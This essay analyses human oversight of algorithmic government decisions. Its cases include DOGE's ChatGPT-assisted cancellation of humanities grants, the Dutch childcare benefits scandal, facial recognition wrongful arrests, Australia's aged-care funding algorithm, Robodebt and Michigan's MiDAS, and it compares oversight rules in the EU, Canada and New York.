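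The government argued that the cancellations lawfully carried out the president's directives and reduced spending. It also argued that the case was a contract dispute and belonged in a different court. Its arguments about who had decided were hard to reconcile. It said that McDonald had made the final decision, but also that any viewpoint discrimination came from ChatGPT and not from the government.

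McDonald testified that he "was the final decider". Judge McMahon did not accept this, because McDonald's own email contradicted it and he could not explain the choices. For example, he did not know why DOGE had kept a grant for encyclopedia entries on revolutionary Virginia. Unlike the Wisconsin court in *Loomis*, McMahon had emails from the time and could check the official's account of his own role against them.

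The judge also rejected the argument about ChatGPT, because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt, set the criterion and adopted the answers, which made the classifications the government's own. People were involved at every step, unlike in Australia's Robodebt scheme or Michigan's MiDAS system, which issued demands automatically, and the court easily found someone to hold responsible.

The challengers had also claimed that it was arbitrary to cancel grants in bulk without considering each one, but McMahon declined to take up that claim. Her decision therefore does not establish that an official must check every output before acting on it. If the chairperson had used ChatGPT to find grantees with overdue financial reports, it is not obvious that any of the three grounds would have applied. Ascher sensibly recommends that agencies use language models only where accountable officials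 can meaningfully review the results, but this goes beyond what the court held.

McMahon ordered the government to rescind the letters and barred it from cancelling the same grants again on similar grounds, but did not order it to pay the money immediately. On the day of the ruling it was unclear whether the government planned to appeal, according to WTOP News' *Judge rules Trump administration’s cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional* (2026). By 30 June the NEH had begun to restore the grants, according to MTSU's First Amendment encyclopedia entry *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*.

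According to the same entry, McDonald cancelled the grants based on information from subordinates. The letters gave the same impression, as did the official record for some time. The government at first gave the court 27 documents, none of which mentioned ChatGPT. In 2025, before the challengers had obtained more, McMahon did not think they were likely to prove that DOGE had exceeded its powers. She changed her mind after the government handed over about 3,700 more documents and the people involved testified. Few people who lose a grant or a benefit can obtain evidence of this kind.

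### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

McDonald could see that some of the reasons were bad but could not act on that knowledge. Dutch benefits staff, by contrast, had the power to examine a family's file but did not know why the system had sent it to them.

The Dutch state pays parents part of their childcare costs in advance and can later reclaim any overpayment. From 2013 the tax authority, which ran the scheme, used a model trained on earlier applications to score applications for the risk that they were incorrect. The applications with the highest scores went to an official for manual review. Amnesty International's report *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that the official received no information about why the model had given a high score.

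Suppose the model flags a mother because the hours of care she claims have doubled since last year. An official who knows this can settle the matter with one call to the nursery. If the official knows only that the file is high-risk, she has to check everything or ask the mother to prove everything, and she may easily mistake a small gap in the paperwork for the problem the model detected. However carefully she reviews the file, she can't correct the model's reasoning without knowing what it was.

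One factor in the model was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and a reviewer who never saw the factors could not object to its use. The Dutch data protection authority concluded in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and it later fined the tax authority €2.75 million.

The selection did so much harm because the tax authority often reclaimed a whole year's benefit over a minor error, such as a small unpaid part of the parents' own contribution. Some families ended up owing tens of thousands of euros. The Council of State, the country's highest general administrative court, accepted this all-or-nothing approach until October 2019, when it ruled that the law allowed smaller repayments. For years, officials had believed that they had no power over the amount, and the court had agreed, so explaining the scores to them would not have solved that problem.

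The risk model accounts for only part of the scandal. In the case that first drew wide attention, a fraud team stopped the benefits of more than two hundred families because they used the same childminding agency, a connection made by people, not the model. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), which criticised ministers, officials, parliament and the courts. The government resigned the following month. The scandal affected tens of thousands of parents, but that total does not show how many the model selected.

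### Arrests after false facial recognition matches

In the American facial recognition cases, the officials had the power, and often the time, to disregard the output. They went wrong by treating it as evidence rather than as a lead.

A facial recognition search compares a face, for example from a shop's security video, with a database of photographs and lists the photographs that look most like it. It can list someone even when the culprit's photograph is not in the database. Police forces that use these searches therefore commonly tell officers that a match is only a reason to investigate further.

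In October 2018 a man stole watches worth about $3,800 from a shop in Detroit. The Michigan State Police ran a still from the shop's video through their facial recognition software, which returned an old driving licence photograph of Robert Williams, a Black man who lived in a nearby suburb. The report to the Detroit police carried a warning that the match was an investigative lead and not sufficient cause for an arrest. A detective then put the photograph in a line-up of six and showed the line-up to a security contractor who had seen the theft only on video, and she picked Williams.

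Police arrested Williams outside his home in January 2020, in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. As Kashmir Hill reported in *The New York Times* that June, Williams held the still next to his face during questioning to show that he was not the man in it, and one of the detectives remarked that the computer must have got it wrong. But the computer had only suggested Williams, and it was the detective who had sought the warrant. Fifteen months had passed since the theft, so lack of time does not explain why nobody had checked where Williams was on the day of the theft.

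The line-up added very little to the software's match, though it seemed to confirm it. Suppose a witness picks the culprit 60% of the time when his photograph is among the six. If the suspect is innocent and looks no more like the culprit than the others do, she picks him by chance one time in six. She is then 3.6 times as likely to pick him if he is guilty as if he is innocent. But the software chose this suspect because he looks like the culprit. If that resemblance leads her to pick him half the time when he is innocent, the ratio falls to 1.2. For a suspect who had a 10% chance of being guilty before the line-up, a pick raises that chance to about 29% with the first ratio but only about 12% with the second. In Williams's case the pick was even weaker evidence, because the contractor was comparing his photograph with the same video that the software had used.

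The detective therefore lacked independent information, and apparently also the competence to notice this. Williams's June 2024 settlement with Detroit addresses both problems. The city paid him $300,000 and agreed to train officers in the risks of the technology. Its police may no longer arrest someone based only on a match, or on a line-up that follows directly from one. They need other reliable evidence linking a suspect to the crime before they show his photograph to a witness. Because this evidence must exist before the line-up, a supervisor or a court can check the rule more easily than a general instruction to treat matches with caution. A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years.

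The settlement binds only Detroit. In January 2025 *The Washington Post* reported that at least eight people in the United States had been wrongfully arrested after facial recognition matches. It examined 23 police departments that kept detailed records and found that 15 had arrested people on the basis of the software's identification, without any independent evidence against them, in most cases contrary to the departments' own rules.

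*The New York Times* reported another case that August. New York police had arrested Trevis Williams (no relation to Robert) after software matched him and the victim picked him out of a line-up. He was about eight inches taller and some 70 pounds heavier than the man she had described, and his phone's location data placed him miles away. This is closer to automation bias than the Detroit case, because the police already had the description that should have made them doubt the match. But they may have trusted the victim's identification more than the software.

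Cases like these can show in detail how a safeguard failed, but not how often it fails, because the known cases are not a representative sample. Williams could fight his because he had a lawyer and had done nothing wrong. Someone with a weaker alibi may plead guilty to a lesser charge, and police do not always disclose that they used facial recognition, so a defendant may never learn that there was a match to challenge. Eight wrongful arrests would be a much higher rate among a thousand arrests that followed a match than among a hundred thousand, and nobody has published the total. The Post's figure of 15 departments out of 23 does not provide it, since it counts departments that did this at least once.

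Part of the missing number may come from Detroit, where the settlement requires police to review every case since 2017 in which they used facial recognition to obtain an arrest warrant.

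## Systems that leave officials no power to change the output

Unlike the detectives in Detroit, who could have ignored the facial recognition match, some officials must accept a system's result because the law or the software allows no other. An Australian aged-care assessor can spend three hours on an older woman's case, conclude that the software has assigned her too little help, and still be unable to change the result.

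Systems whose output officials cannot change mostly apply fixed rules and calculations rather than predictions learned from data, which makes them easier to check than a risk score for anyone who can see the rules.

### From an interview to a funding level

Australia's Support at Home program, which began on 1 November 2025, pays for help that keeps older people out of residential care. It has eight funding levels, worth A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year, according to *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone's listening* in the Hindustan Times. Placing a person one level too high or too low changes their funding by A$5,300 to A$20,000 a year.

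An assessor interviews each applicant and enters the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT). If necessary, the assessor also uses one or more of 11 standard clinical instruments, such as tests of memory or mobility. One algorithm then sets the funding level, and another sets the priority, which affects how long the applicant waits for the money.

Papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing released under freedom of information law describe three layers in the funding calculation. The first identifies what the person can and cannot do. The second considers how well the person's present arrangements meet those needs. Two men who both need help to shower would look the same in the first layer, but the second would distinguish a man who lives with a daughter who helps him every morning from one who lives alone. The third layer adjusts for "compounding factors", which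 make a person's care more complex than that of others with similar abilities and support. It uses regression equations, which give each factor a numerical weight.

The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* calls the tool a "rules-based algorithm". This describes the first two layers well, but regression weights normally come from data. According to the Hindustan Times article, there is no public evidence that the developers used the best method, which is to compare assessments with the care people turn out to need and then check whether the services they receive work well. Instead, the developers relied on experts' estimates of how much support people would need. If they fitted the weights to those estimates, the tool can at best reproduce what experts would have said on average about people with the same answers.

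Assessors can also write free-text notes, but the algorithm doesn't use them. Officials told a Senate hearing that the notes help assessors write a support plan. If an assessor notes that a client's husband does all the lifting and is about to have surgery, the note may improve the plan but can't increase the funding for it.

### What the assessor decides

Under the Aged Care Act, an official called an assessment delegate decides each person's funding level. But the delegate must follow criteria in the Aged Care Rules 2025, and the department's legal position is that the criteria do not allow the delegate to approve any ongoing level except the one the algorithm generates.

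At the hearing, Senator David Pocock asked what the delegate was for. According to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*, the department's Julia Atkinson replied that the assessor decides to run the algorithm and confirms that the answers accurately represent the person, but does not decide the algorithm's outcome.

This check is useful because someone may have ticked the wrong box, but it covers only the input and does not help when accurate answers produce an unsuitable level. The majority in *Pintarich* looked for a mental process that led to the conclusion in the letter. An aged-care delegate who has reached a conclusion about the answers can approve the funding without reaching one about the funding itself.

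The software still has an override button, but the assessment manual of November 2025 restricts it to short-term care, such as end-of-life support, and to residential care. Assessors may not use it, for example, to move someone from level 3 to level 4. They must give a reason for each override, and the department monitors overrides and raises improper ones with the organisations that employ the assessors. The department said it would at first do this in a "supportive and educational" way. These assessors have less authority than the hurried officials in earlier examples, who were formally allowed to disagree with the output.

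### The argument from consistency

The government decided to remove the override in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget. Greg Pugh, a senior official in the department, told the Senate that under the old system people with similar clinical needs often received very different help, depending on where they lived and who assessed them.

There are serious reasons to leave officials no power to change the output. The head of the Dutch student grants office could once refuse a student he had seen arrive by car, and few people would want that discretion restored. Money is also limited, and an assessor who raises one client's level of help sees the benefit to that client but not the longer wait it causes for someone else. Applicants who get too much help are unlikely to complain, so overrides might mostly raise costs.

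Pugh's evidence is weaker than his argument. He said that about 20–25% of the old home care packages were approved at level four, then the highest, but as many as 60% in some jurisdictions. Those jurisdictions may have had frailer applicants. The department could have measured inconsistency between assessors by sending two of them separately to the same people and comparing the results. Pugh also pointed to A$4 billion in unspent package funds as a sign that some people had received more than they needed, but people may leave money unspent because no provider has staff available. The aged care minister, Sam Rae, cited limited provider capacity when critics raised an A$1.4 billion underspend in the last financial year.

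Even perfect consistency does not guarantee accuracy. Suppose 100 people give identical answers, and the algorithm assigns them all to level 5. That level is right for 80 of them, but the other 20 need level 7 for reasons the questions do not cover.

| Arrangement | People who need level 7 and get it | People wrongly raised to level 7 | Total wrong levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| No override | 0 of 20 | 0 of 80 | 20 |
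| Assessors who override selectively | 12 of 20 | 4 of 80 | 12 |
| Assessors who override generously | 16 of 20 | 24 of 80 | 28 |

Only the first arrangement treats people with the same answers alike. The second makes fewer mistakes, and the third makes more and costs the most. The government could have tested which of the last two rows describes Australian assessors before it removed the override. The result matters less to people who value equal treatment for its own sake, but they still have to explain why people with the same recorded answers count as alike when their needs differ.

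The algorithm also can't make the answers consistent. One assessor may record that a woman can shower alone, and another that she can do so only on good days. About 24% of assessments take place by telephone, so the assessor cannot watch the person stand up. Assessors who cannot change the level may also start to choose answers that produce the level they think is right, and the record would then show full agreement with the algorithm. Spanish police officers could choose answers this way by completing the VioGén questionnaire again.

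### What assessors and designers objected to

Assessors complain that the tool "handcuffs" their professional judgment, according to Aged Care Insite's *Integrated Assessment Tool*. Lynda Henderson, who helped design the system, described her "fury" that it had become a prescriptive algorithm. Her objection has some merit, because the tool may be good enough to guide assessors' decisions but not to dictate them.

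The department had received a warning on this point. In 2023 it collected 22,002 assessments in a three-month trial and hired the consultancy Taylor Fry to review the data. Taylor Fry mainly judged whether the data could support a classification system that worked alongside human funding decisions. Its remit did not cover whether the system would perform well enough to remove the human decision-maker. It also thought it prudent to run such a system for a period before letting it determine funding.

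Assessors used each of three instruments, two for incontinence and one for depression, in under 3% of the 22,002 assessments, or fewer than about 660. Taylor Fry thought this was probably because few people met the criteria for using them. Still, the weight that the algorithm gives to depression, for example, may be based on far fewer people than the full data set contains.

The Hindustan Times article objects that each of the 11 instruments has its own error rate and that the errors compound. If each one misclassified 5% of people independently, the chance of at least one error across all 11 would be about 43%. But many people need only some of the instruments, and one error would not necessarily change the level. The article's stronger objection is that nobody has published a study of how well the combined assessment predicts the care people need.

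Defenders and critics also disagree about whether anyone trialled the system. Aged Care Guide reports that officials admitted at Senate estimates that nobody had trialled the algorithm before the rollout, while the department refers to its 22,000 live trials. Both accounts can be true, because the 2023 trial was mainly meant to collect data for refining the classification system, not to test the finished algorithm.

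### The Ombudsman's report

In a report published on 26 October 2026, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, found that the department had administered the system unreasonably. Orange City Life quotes him as saying that a reasonable person would "lack confidence that the system is in fact fair and consistent". This challenges the government's main argument for removing discretion, which was that doing so would make the system fair and consistent.

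He also found that the department may still not understand "key components of the legal framework it created". UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair* reports that the department had not checked whether all assessors had the clinical qualifications they needed, or made sure that assessment organisations met the quality controls in their contracts. Both the algorithm and overrides depend on good assessors, so these failures weaken the argument for each.

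EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that the Ombudsman described the tool as a "technological black box". An internal email of October 2025 had described the algorithm as "not a black box model" and said that independent experts could examine it. The writer seems to have meant that its equations are simple enough to follow. But the Rules, as the email also notes, set out only the first two layers and omit the regression equations, so the tool is still a black box to applicants, who cannot see the formula even if it is simple.

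The department published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October, less than three weeks before the report. Anderson welcomed this but could not yet tell whether outside experts could use the information to reproduce a result. A good test of openness would be whether a family's adviser could enter the recorded answers, obtain the same level and see which answer, if different, would have changed it.

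In its defence, the department cited the 2023 trial and more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25, which had informed changes to the algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

His report does not show how often the algorithm is wrong, because he did not test its clinical results. Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) describes one complaint from the report, made by the family of a woman with a progressive neurological disease who faced a wait of ten to eleven months. Such a case can show that a person had nobody to turn to, but not how many others are in her position.

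The most important of Anderson's ten recommendations was to change the law so that delegates can substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests. The department only "noted" this recommendation and pointed to a narrower procedure for escalating complex cases.

### Parliament and the proposed review route

By then the issue had been before Parliament for months. Senator Anne Ruston, the opposition's aged care spokeswoman, had introduced a bill to restore the override. It would also let people assessed since November 2025 seek reassessment and require notices to explain how the tool was used, according to HelloCare (2026). *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (Egan, 2026) reports that the Senate passed the bill although the governing Labor party voted against it. In August Labor moved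 to shut down debate, and the bill stalled.

In July Rae promised his own mechanism for assessors to refer results to the department if they thought them wrong. The government now expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027. It has also ordered an independent review of the funding and priority mechanisms, which is due to be published in the first half of 2027.

Anderson doubted that the July proposal was enough. Both plans let a person correct the result, but an override at assessment gives that power to someone who has just spoken to the applicant, while a referral gives it to someone at the department who has only the file. A referral also adds a queue to a system in which about 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment in October 2025. However, a small central team could apply one standard to the whole country, which would preserve more of the consistency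 the government wants. It would also see every referral and could notice if many concerned the same kind of patient.

In November 2026 a Senate committee published an interim report with 19 recommendations. It called for an immediate change in the law to allow human intervention at the point of assessment, according to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*. The recommendation did not change the law, and delegates remained bound by the algorithm.

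Senators argued that the algorithms often underestimate what people need. Aged Care Guide's figures on internal reviews give this some support. Reviewers changed 132 (59%) of the 224 decisions they decided on the merits and affirmed the other 92. Another 215 people withdrew their requests, and 102 requests had no legal standing. Earlier figures were much better for the department, with 24 changes among 181 finalised reviews.

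Neither figure measures the algorithm's error rate, because people with the worst results are more likely to ask for a review and those who received too much money have no reason to. The figures also do not separate reviews that corrected an answer from those that questioned the level itself. A reviewer who applies the same Rules can correct a wrong answer, but presumably has to accept the level that the right answers produce.

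The tool's effect on people's health is even harder to isolate. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home program Senate inquiry* (2026) lists the tool's flaws among the problems that often accelerate older people's decline, along with long waits, higher prices and the charges people have to pay. Restoring officials' power to override the tool would not shorten waits for funding or staff.

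### Robodebt

Critics often compare the tool with Robodebt, the scheme that Australia's welfare agency, Centrelink, used from 2015 to 2019 to claim back benefits. Robodebt compared the income people had reported each fortnight with the annual income in tax records. If the two differed and the person did not explain the difference, it spread the annual figure evenly over the fortnights and treated the result as proof of debt.

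Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no income. Her tax record shows A$26,000. Dividing that by the year's 26 fortnights gives A$1,000, so she appears to have concealed that amount in every fortnight on benefits. The arithmetic is correct, but the law based her entitlement on what she actually earned in each fortnight.

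The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, explained how the department removed the staff checks that would have caught this. Compliance officers had previously investigated mismatches themselves and could require employers to produce payroll records. Under Robodebt, the department made recipients find the evidence and applied the average if they did not. The commission considered the removal of the human element a key factor in the harm.

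Recipients were poorly equipped to take over the work. The Register's *Oz senate committee says 'robo-debt' program was 'set up to fail'* (2017) reports that the department had advised people to keep records for six months, although the system could raise debts going back years. The system sent 20,000 notices a week and had sent 200,000 by the time of the Senate inquiry.

That inquiry could not establish an error rate because the department denied that asking people to respond to its assessments was an error. Under that reasoning, no notice could count as wrong, even though people who failed to respond owed money.

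Government senators defended the scheme by saying that anyone could ask for a review. iTnews' *Govt rejects damning report on DHS' robodebt program* reports that they also cited an April 2017 Ombudsman's report, which they said had found the underlying technology sound. The scheme was unlawful. The government conceded in court in 2019 that averaged income alone could not prove a debt, and a later court settlement recorded about A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts raised against some 433,000 people. An inquiry into how an agency runs a system can miss a fault in the rule the system applies, which is a good reason to test the aged-care tool's clinical results as well as its administration.

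Australia's Robodebt system removed the official's investigation, so nobody discovered that the woman had lost her job. The country's aged-care tool keeps the investigation but removes the official's power to act on the findings. It should therefore make fewer factual mistakes, but an assessor who discovers an unusual fact may have no way to use it.

According to EconoTimes, the Ombudsman found that the department had not complied with two of the Royal Commission's recommendations. The first was that agencies should explain automated decisions in plain language, publish the rules and algorithms behind them, and give people a way to have a decision reviewed. The second was that the government should make a body responsible for checking how such systems produce decisions.

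### Fraud findings in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency went further than Robodebt by using software to accuse people of fraud. From October 2013 to August 2015, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) searched records for discrepancies and issued fraud findings, many with no human involvement. Like Robodebt, it could spread a person's earnings evenly over a period, in this case a quarter, making it look as though they had worked while claiming benefits. It sent suspects a questionnaire, often through an online account they no longer used, and could treat a failure to reply within ten days as grounds for a fraud finding. The penalty could be four times the disputed benefit.

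In an early review, the agency found that 93% of 22,427 findings made by the software were wrong. Robert Charette's account in *IEEE Spectrum* (2018) gives the results of a fuller review.

| How MiDAS cases were decided | Fraud findings | Share found wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

These figures imply about 44,000 wrong findings, and sources usually put the number of people wrongly accused at about 40,000. Some of these people may still have been overpaid by mistake, because fraud also requires intent to deceive, which a mismatch between two records cannot establish.

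The error rate was lower where staff took part, but this does not show how much they helped, because the agency did not assign cases at random and may have sent staff different kinds of cases. Even so, 44% is a terrible error rate for findings that a person had a chance to stop. In October 2022, more than seven years after the period of wrongful findings ended, the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action.

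### When the law changes but the software does not

In Robodebt, the department gave the software a power that had no basis in law. In a later case, Australian agencies automatically cancelled job seekers' payments between April 2022 and July 2024 without the oversight that amended legislation required, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework*. The Ombudsman found the cancellations unlawful and said that the agencies had not ensured that their processes and computer systems complied with the new law.

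Parliament had given people a safeguard, but the software kept cancelling payments as before. If Parliament restores the aged-care override, the manual, the training and the monitoring that now discourages its use will therefore also have to change, although the override button already exists.

### When a rule may bind

Binding rules are not wrong in themselves, since nobody expects an official to favour some applicants by changing the pension age. Objections to these systems have to concern who made the rule, whether people can read it, and who can correct it when it does not fit a case.

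In *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983), long before agencies used software of this kind, the US Supreme Court considered a printed grid that the Social Security Administration uses to decide many disability claims. An official establishes a claimant's age, education, work experience and physical capacity, and the grid directs a finding of "disabled" or "not disabled". Carmen Campbell, a former hotel maid with a back condition, objected that the agency had not identified particular jobs she could do. The court upheld the grid. The agency had adopted it through public rulemaking, and claimants could still offer evidence that it did not apply to them. Where someone has limitations that the grid does not cover, such as a mental illness, the official uses it only as a guide.

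Robodebt would have failed at the first step, because neither Parliament nor a valid regulation had authorised the department to treat an average as proof. The aged-care tool has a much better legal basis, since the Act requires delegates to follow criteria, methods or procedures prescribed in the Rules. But the Rules omit the equations in the third layer, so it could be argued that the department has bound its delegates to something the Rules never prescribed. Even if a court rejected that argument, Parliament and the public would still have had no proper chance to examine the weights in those equations before they took effect. Citron made much the same complaint about the programmers in Colorado.

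Publishing the equations would help an applicant find a mistake, but even a correctly calculated result can be unsuitable, because she may have a need that no question covers. One remedy is to change the rule for everyone like her. In June 2026 the government gave people with motor neurone disease, which can progress very quickly, priority access to aged care. Huq prefers this kind of repair, and it keeps the system consistent because everyone with the diagnosis benefits. However, it does not help a person with a rarer disease that progresses just as fast until enough people like her have complained for someone to write another rule.

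She needs someone who can depart from the rule now. German administrative law partly provides for this. An agency that decides automatically must consider relevant facts that the automated procedure would miss. The Australian route for exceptional circumstances could do the same, but only if the reviewer may change the funding level. A reviewer who may only check the answers and run the algorithm again would have no more power than the assessor.

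## Institutional designs and the evidence for them

Australia's aged-care rules are unusual because they give officials no power over the result. Most policies on government algorithms leave officials that power, on the assumption that they will use it well. To examine this assumption, Green collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents, manuals and court rulings that prescribe a role for people when governments use algorithms.

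Twenty of the 41 policies restrict decisions made solely by automated means, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and ten of those concern risk assessments in American criminal justice and child protection. The other seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. None defines the term precisely, but they suggest that an official must be able to disagree with the output, understand how the system works, and consider all the relevant information rather than rely on the output.

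Green first objects that people cannot do what these policies require. Restrictions on solely automated decisions do not affect most courts, where a judge signs every order. Discretion often makes decisions worse, for example when judges override recommendations to release defendants. He also doubts that meaningful human involvement would help, because explanations can make people trust wrong advice, and automation bias has persisted after training and explicit instructions to check the system. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for imaginary patients. Their choices became less accurate when the software gave a wrong recommendation with a limited but easily understood explanation.

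Agencies usually adopt software because they expect it to predict better than their staff, yet they then ask the same staff to spot its bad predictions. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an impossible task in 1983, and Green adds that judging the quality of a prediction is harder than making one.

Green's second objection is that oversight makes flawed tools look acceptable. Austria's public employment service praised its algorithm for objectivity and precision, but described it as a mere "second opinion" when critics pointed out its limits. Detroit's police chief blamed the investigation, not the facial recognition, for the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams. Green replies that the chief and the vendors had chosen the system, while the detective had little say in it.

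However, some reviewers do catch errors. Staff on the Allegheny County hotline rejected some wrong scores, which Green mentions only briefly, and some judges made better decisions than an algorithm recommended. Both groups had information that the software lacked. The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than Green's, that an agency shouldn't assume its officials can catch errors until it has checked.

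Green's proposal would require this check. An agency would have to publish a written justification before using an algorithm. He would prohibit some uses, including facial recognition by police. For other uses, the agency would have to consider how much individual discretion the decision needs and whether the algorithm is trustworthy, meaning that open and rigorous tests show it is accurate and fair for the task.

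| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly people decide, using the algorithm only where research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm decides | Mainly people decide, using the algorithm only where research shows a benefit |

People would still disagree about which column a decision belongs in. Huq treats bail as a prediction and would presumably put it in the left-hand column. Green thinks judges must balance the prediction against other considerations, which puts bail in the right-hand column.

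An agency that wants to combine people and software would also need experimental evidence that the combination improves decisions, which none of the surveyed policies required before a system went into use. The public or an elected body would then approve or reject the plan. Green's model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to report on any surveillance technology they want to use. The City Council then holds a public meeting and decides whether to allow it.

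Green's proposal would move responsibility to the leaders who choose a tool. It might have stopped Robodebt, because a lawyer could have found the flaw in the averaging rule before anyone installed the software. But the proposal needs testing too. A council may approve a popular tool on weak evidence, and no experiment before adoption can reproduce years of routine use. So Green also wants agencies to keep monitoring how officials use a tool, for example by checking overrides for racial disparities.

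### European rules on oversight

The EU AI Act regulates AI systems that it classes as high-risk, including many that public bodies use to assess benefit claims or investigate crime. The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design these systems so that the people who oversee them can understand their limits, interpret their output correctly, and disregard, override or reverse that output in any particular situation. Overseers must also be able to stop the system and "remain aware" of automation bias, although awareness is a weak remedy because the bias persists after training.

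For remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in a public place, the article prohibits anyone from acting on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it.

How much the second checker helps depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. Suppose a trained checker accepts 30% of false matches. If the two checkers' mistakes are independent, both will accept 9% of false matches. But they look at the same two faces, which the software paired because they are alike. If the second checker accepts 80% of the false matches that the first accepted, both will accept 24%. Different evidence, such as where the suspect was that day, would help more than a second look at the photographs.

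EU or national law can also waive the check as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum. The exception covers many of the public bodies most likely to use the technology.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. The list does not include time, though "support" could cover it. Organisations must also tell people when a listed system helps to make decisions about them, and keep the system's logs for at least six months, though an appeal or an audit can easily take longer. Police may not make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on a facial recognition search of recorded images, a rule much like the one in the Detroit settlement.

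Officials have not yet worked under these duties. The National Law Review reports that an amending regulation of July 2026 postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, gives the same date.

It is also unclear how regulators will test compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes methods ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist can confirm that a system has a stop button and that staff took a course, but only an experiment or a careful audit can show how many wrong outputs the staff catch. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a system "effectively" but sets no minimum standard for effectiveness.

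### Canada and New York

Canada's federal government links its safeguards to the probable effects of a decision. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires a senior official to complete and publish an impact assessment before a system goes into use. According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the assessment's percentage score determines which of four impact levels applies. Before its amendment in June 2025, the directive had the following requirements.

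| Level | Expected impact | Who may decide | Staff training | Special approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, usually brief and reversible | The system alone | None | None |
| II | Moderate, probably short-term and reversible | The system alone | Documentation | None |
| III | High, lasting and hard to reverse | A person makes the final decision | Documentation and courses | Head of the department |
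| IV | Very high, permanent | A person makes the final decision | Documentation and repeated courses, with proof of completion | Treasury Board |

The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that the directive also applies when an officer makes the final decision. A department therefore can't avoid it by having someone sign off on the outputs. The directive also covers systems that apply fixed rules. The EU AI Act covers only AI, so a simple calculation like Robodebt's would probably fall outside it.

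The impact level also depends on a threshold, and the department that wants the system supplies the answers used to determine it. A department might place benefit refusals at level II because an appeal can reverse them, although a claimant who loses her home in the meantime may not get it back. The directive requires a person to make the decision only above level II, and it sets no minimum time for that person to spend on it.

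In its consultation draft *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the Government of Canada proposed that departments record complaints and overrides and use them to find and correct problems. These records would give departments some of the data they need to evaluate human review. According to the government's *Progress on AI in government*, the 2025 amendments strengthened testing, monitoring and the accountability of senior officials.

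New York State came closer to requiring effective authority. Its Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-making in Government (LOADinG) Act was signed in December 2024. As passed, it barred state agencies from using automated systems to decide on public benefits, among other matters, without continuing human review. Reviewers needed training, an understanding of the system's limits, and authority to approve, refuse or change its result. Agencies also had to assess each system regularly and stop using it if they found that it discriminated. Amendments in early 2025 removed most of these requirements before anyone could learn whether they worked, leaving mainly an inventory of AI systems and disclosure of tools that agencies use in employment decisions.

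### A named official with power to depart

In its 2025 paper, the EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight from work by Sterz and colleagues. The official needs a way to intervene, enough information to evaluate the output, real freedom to reject it, and intentions that fit the role. The simplest way for agencies to try to create these conditions is to give a named official the legal power to substitute her own result. Critics of Australia's aged-care tool want to restore this power.

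A name on a letter is weak evidence of who made the decision, as the letters with McDonald's typed signature showed. The software should record who opened the file and who chose the result, and a manager who reverses an override should have to sign for the reversal. Otherwise managers can informally take away caseworkers' power to override. The EDPS reports that some local managers in Poland discouraged or prohibited caseworkers from changing an unemployed person's profile because they feared scrutiny from above.

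An oversight body needs power as well as expertise. In 2020 England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm that gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but according to the European Data Protection Supervisor, the group could not change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

The evidence is mixed on whether letting officials override an automated prediction or classification improves decisions. Hotline staff in Allegheny County used this power well, but judges in Kentucky used it in ways that widened the racial gap in detention. None of the studies of officials at work compared officials who could override with similar officials who could not. Australia could have made this comparison by removing the override in some regions before others.

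### A judgment recorded before the output

Even an official with full power over the decision may anchor on the score. To prevent this, the software can hide the score until she has entered a provisional decision and a short reason. She may change her decision after seeing the score, and the software logs both her provisional and final decisions.

The main support for this remedy comes from experiments on cognitive forcing and on the timing of advice, which took place outside public offices. Wrong advice can also mislead professionals. The EDPS describes a study in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions from software. Wrong suggestions made them significantly less accurate, regardless of their experience. The study did not test the remedy, and how well it works on benefits officers is unknown.

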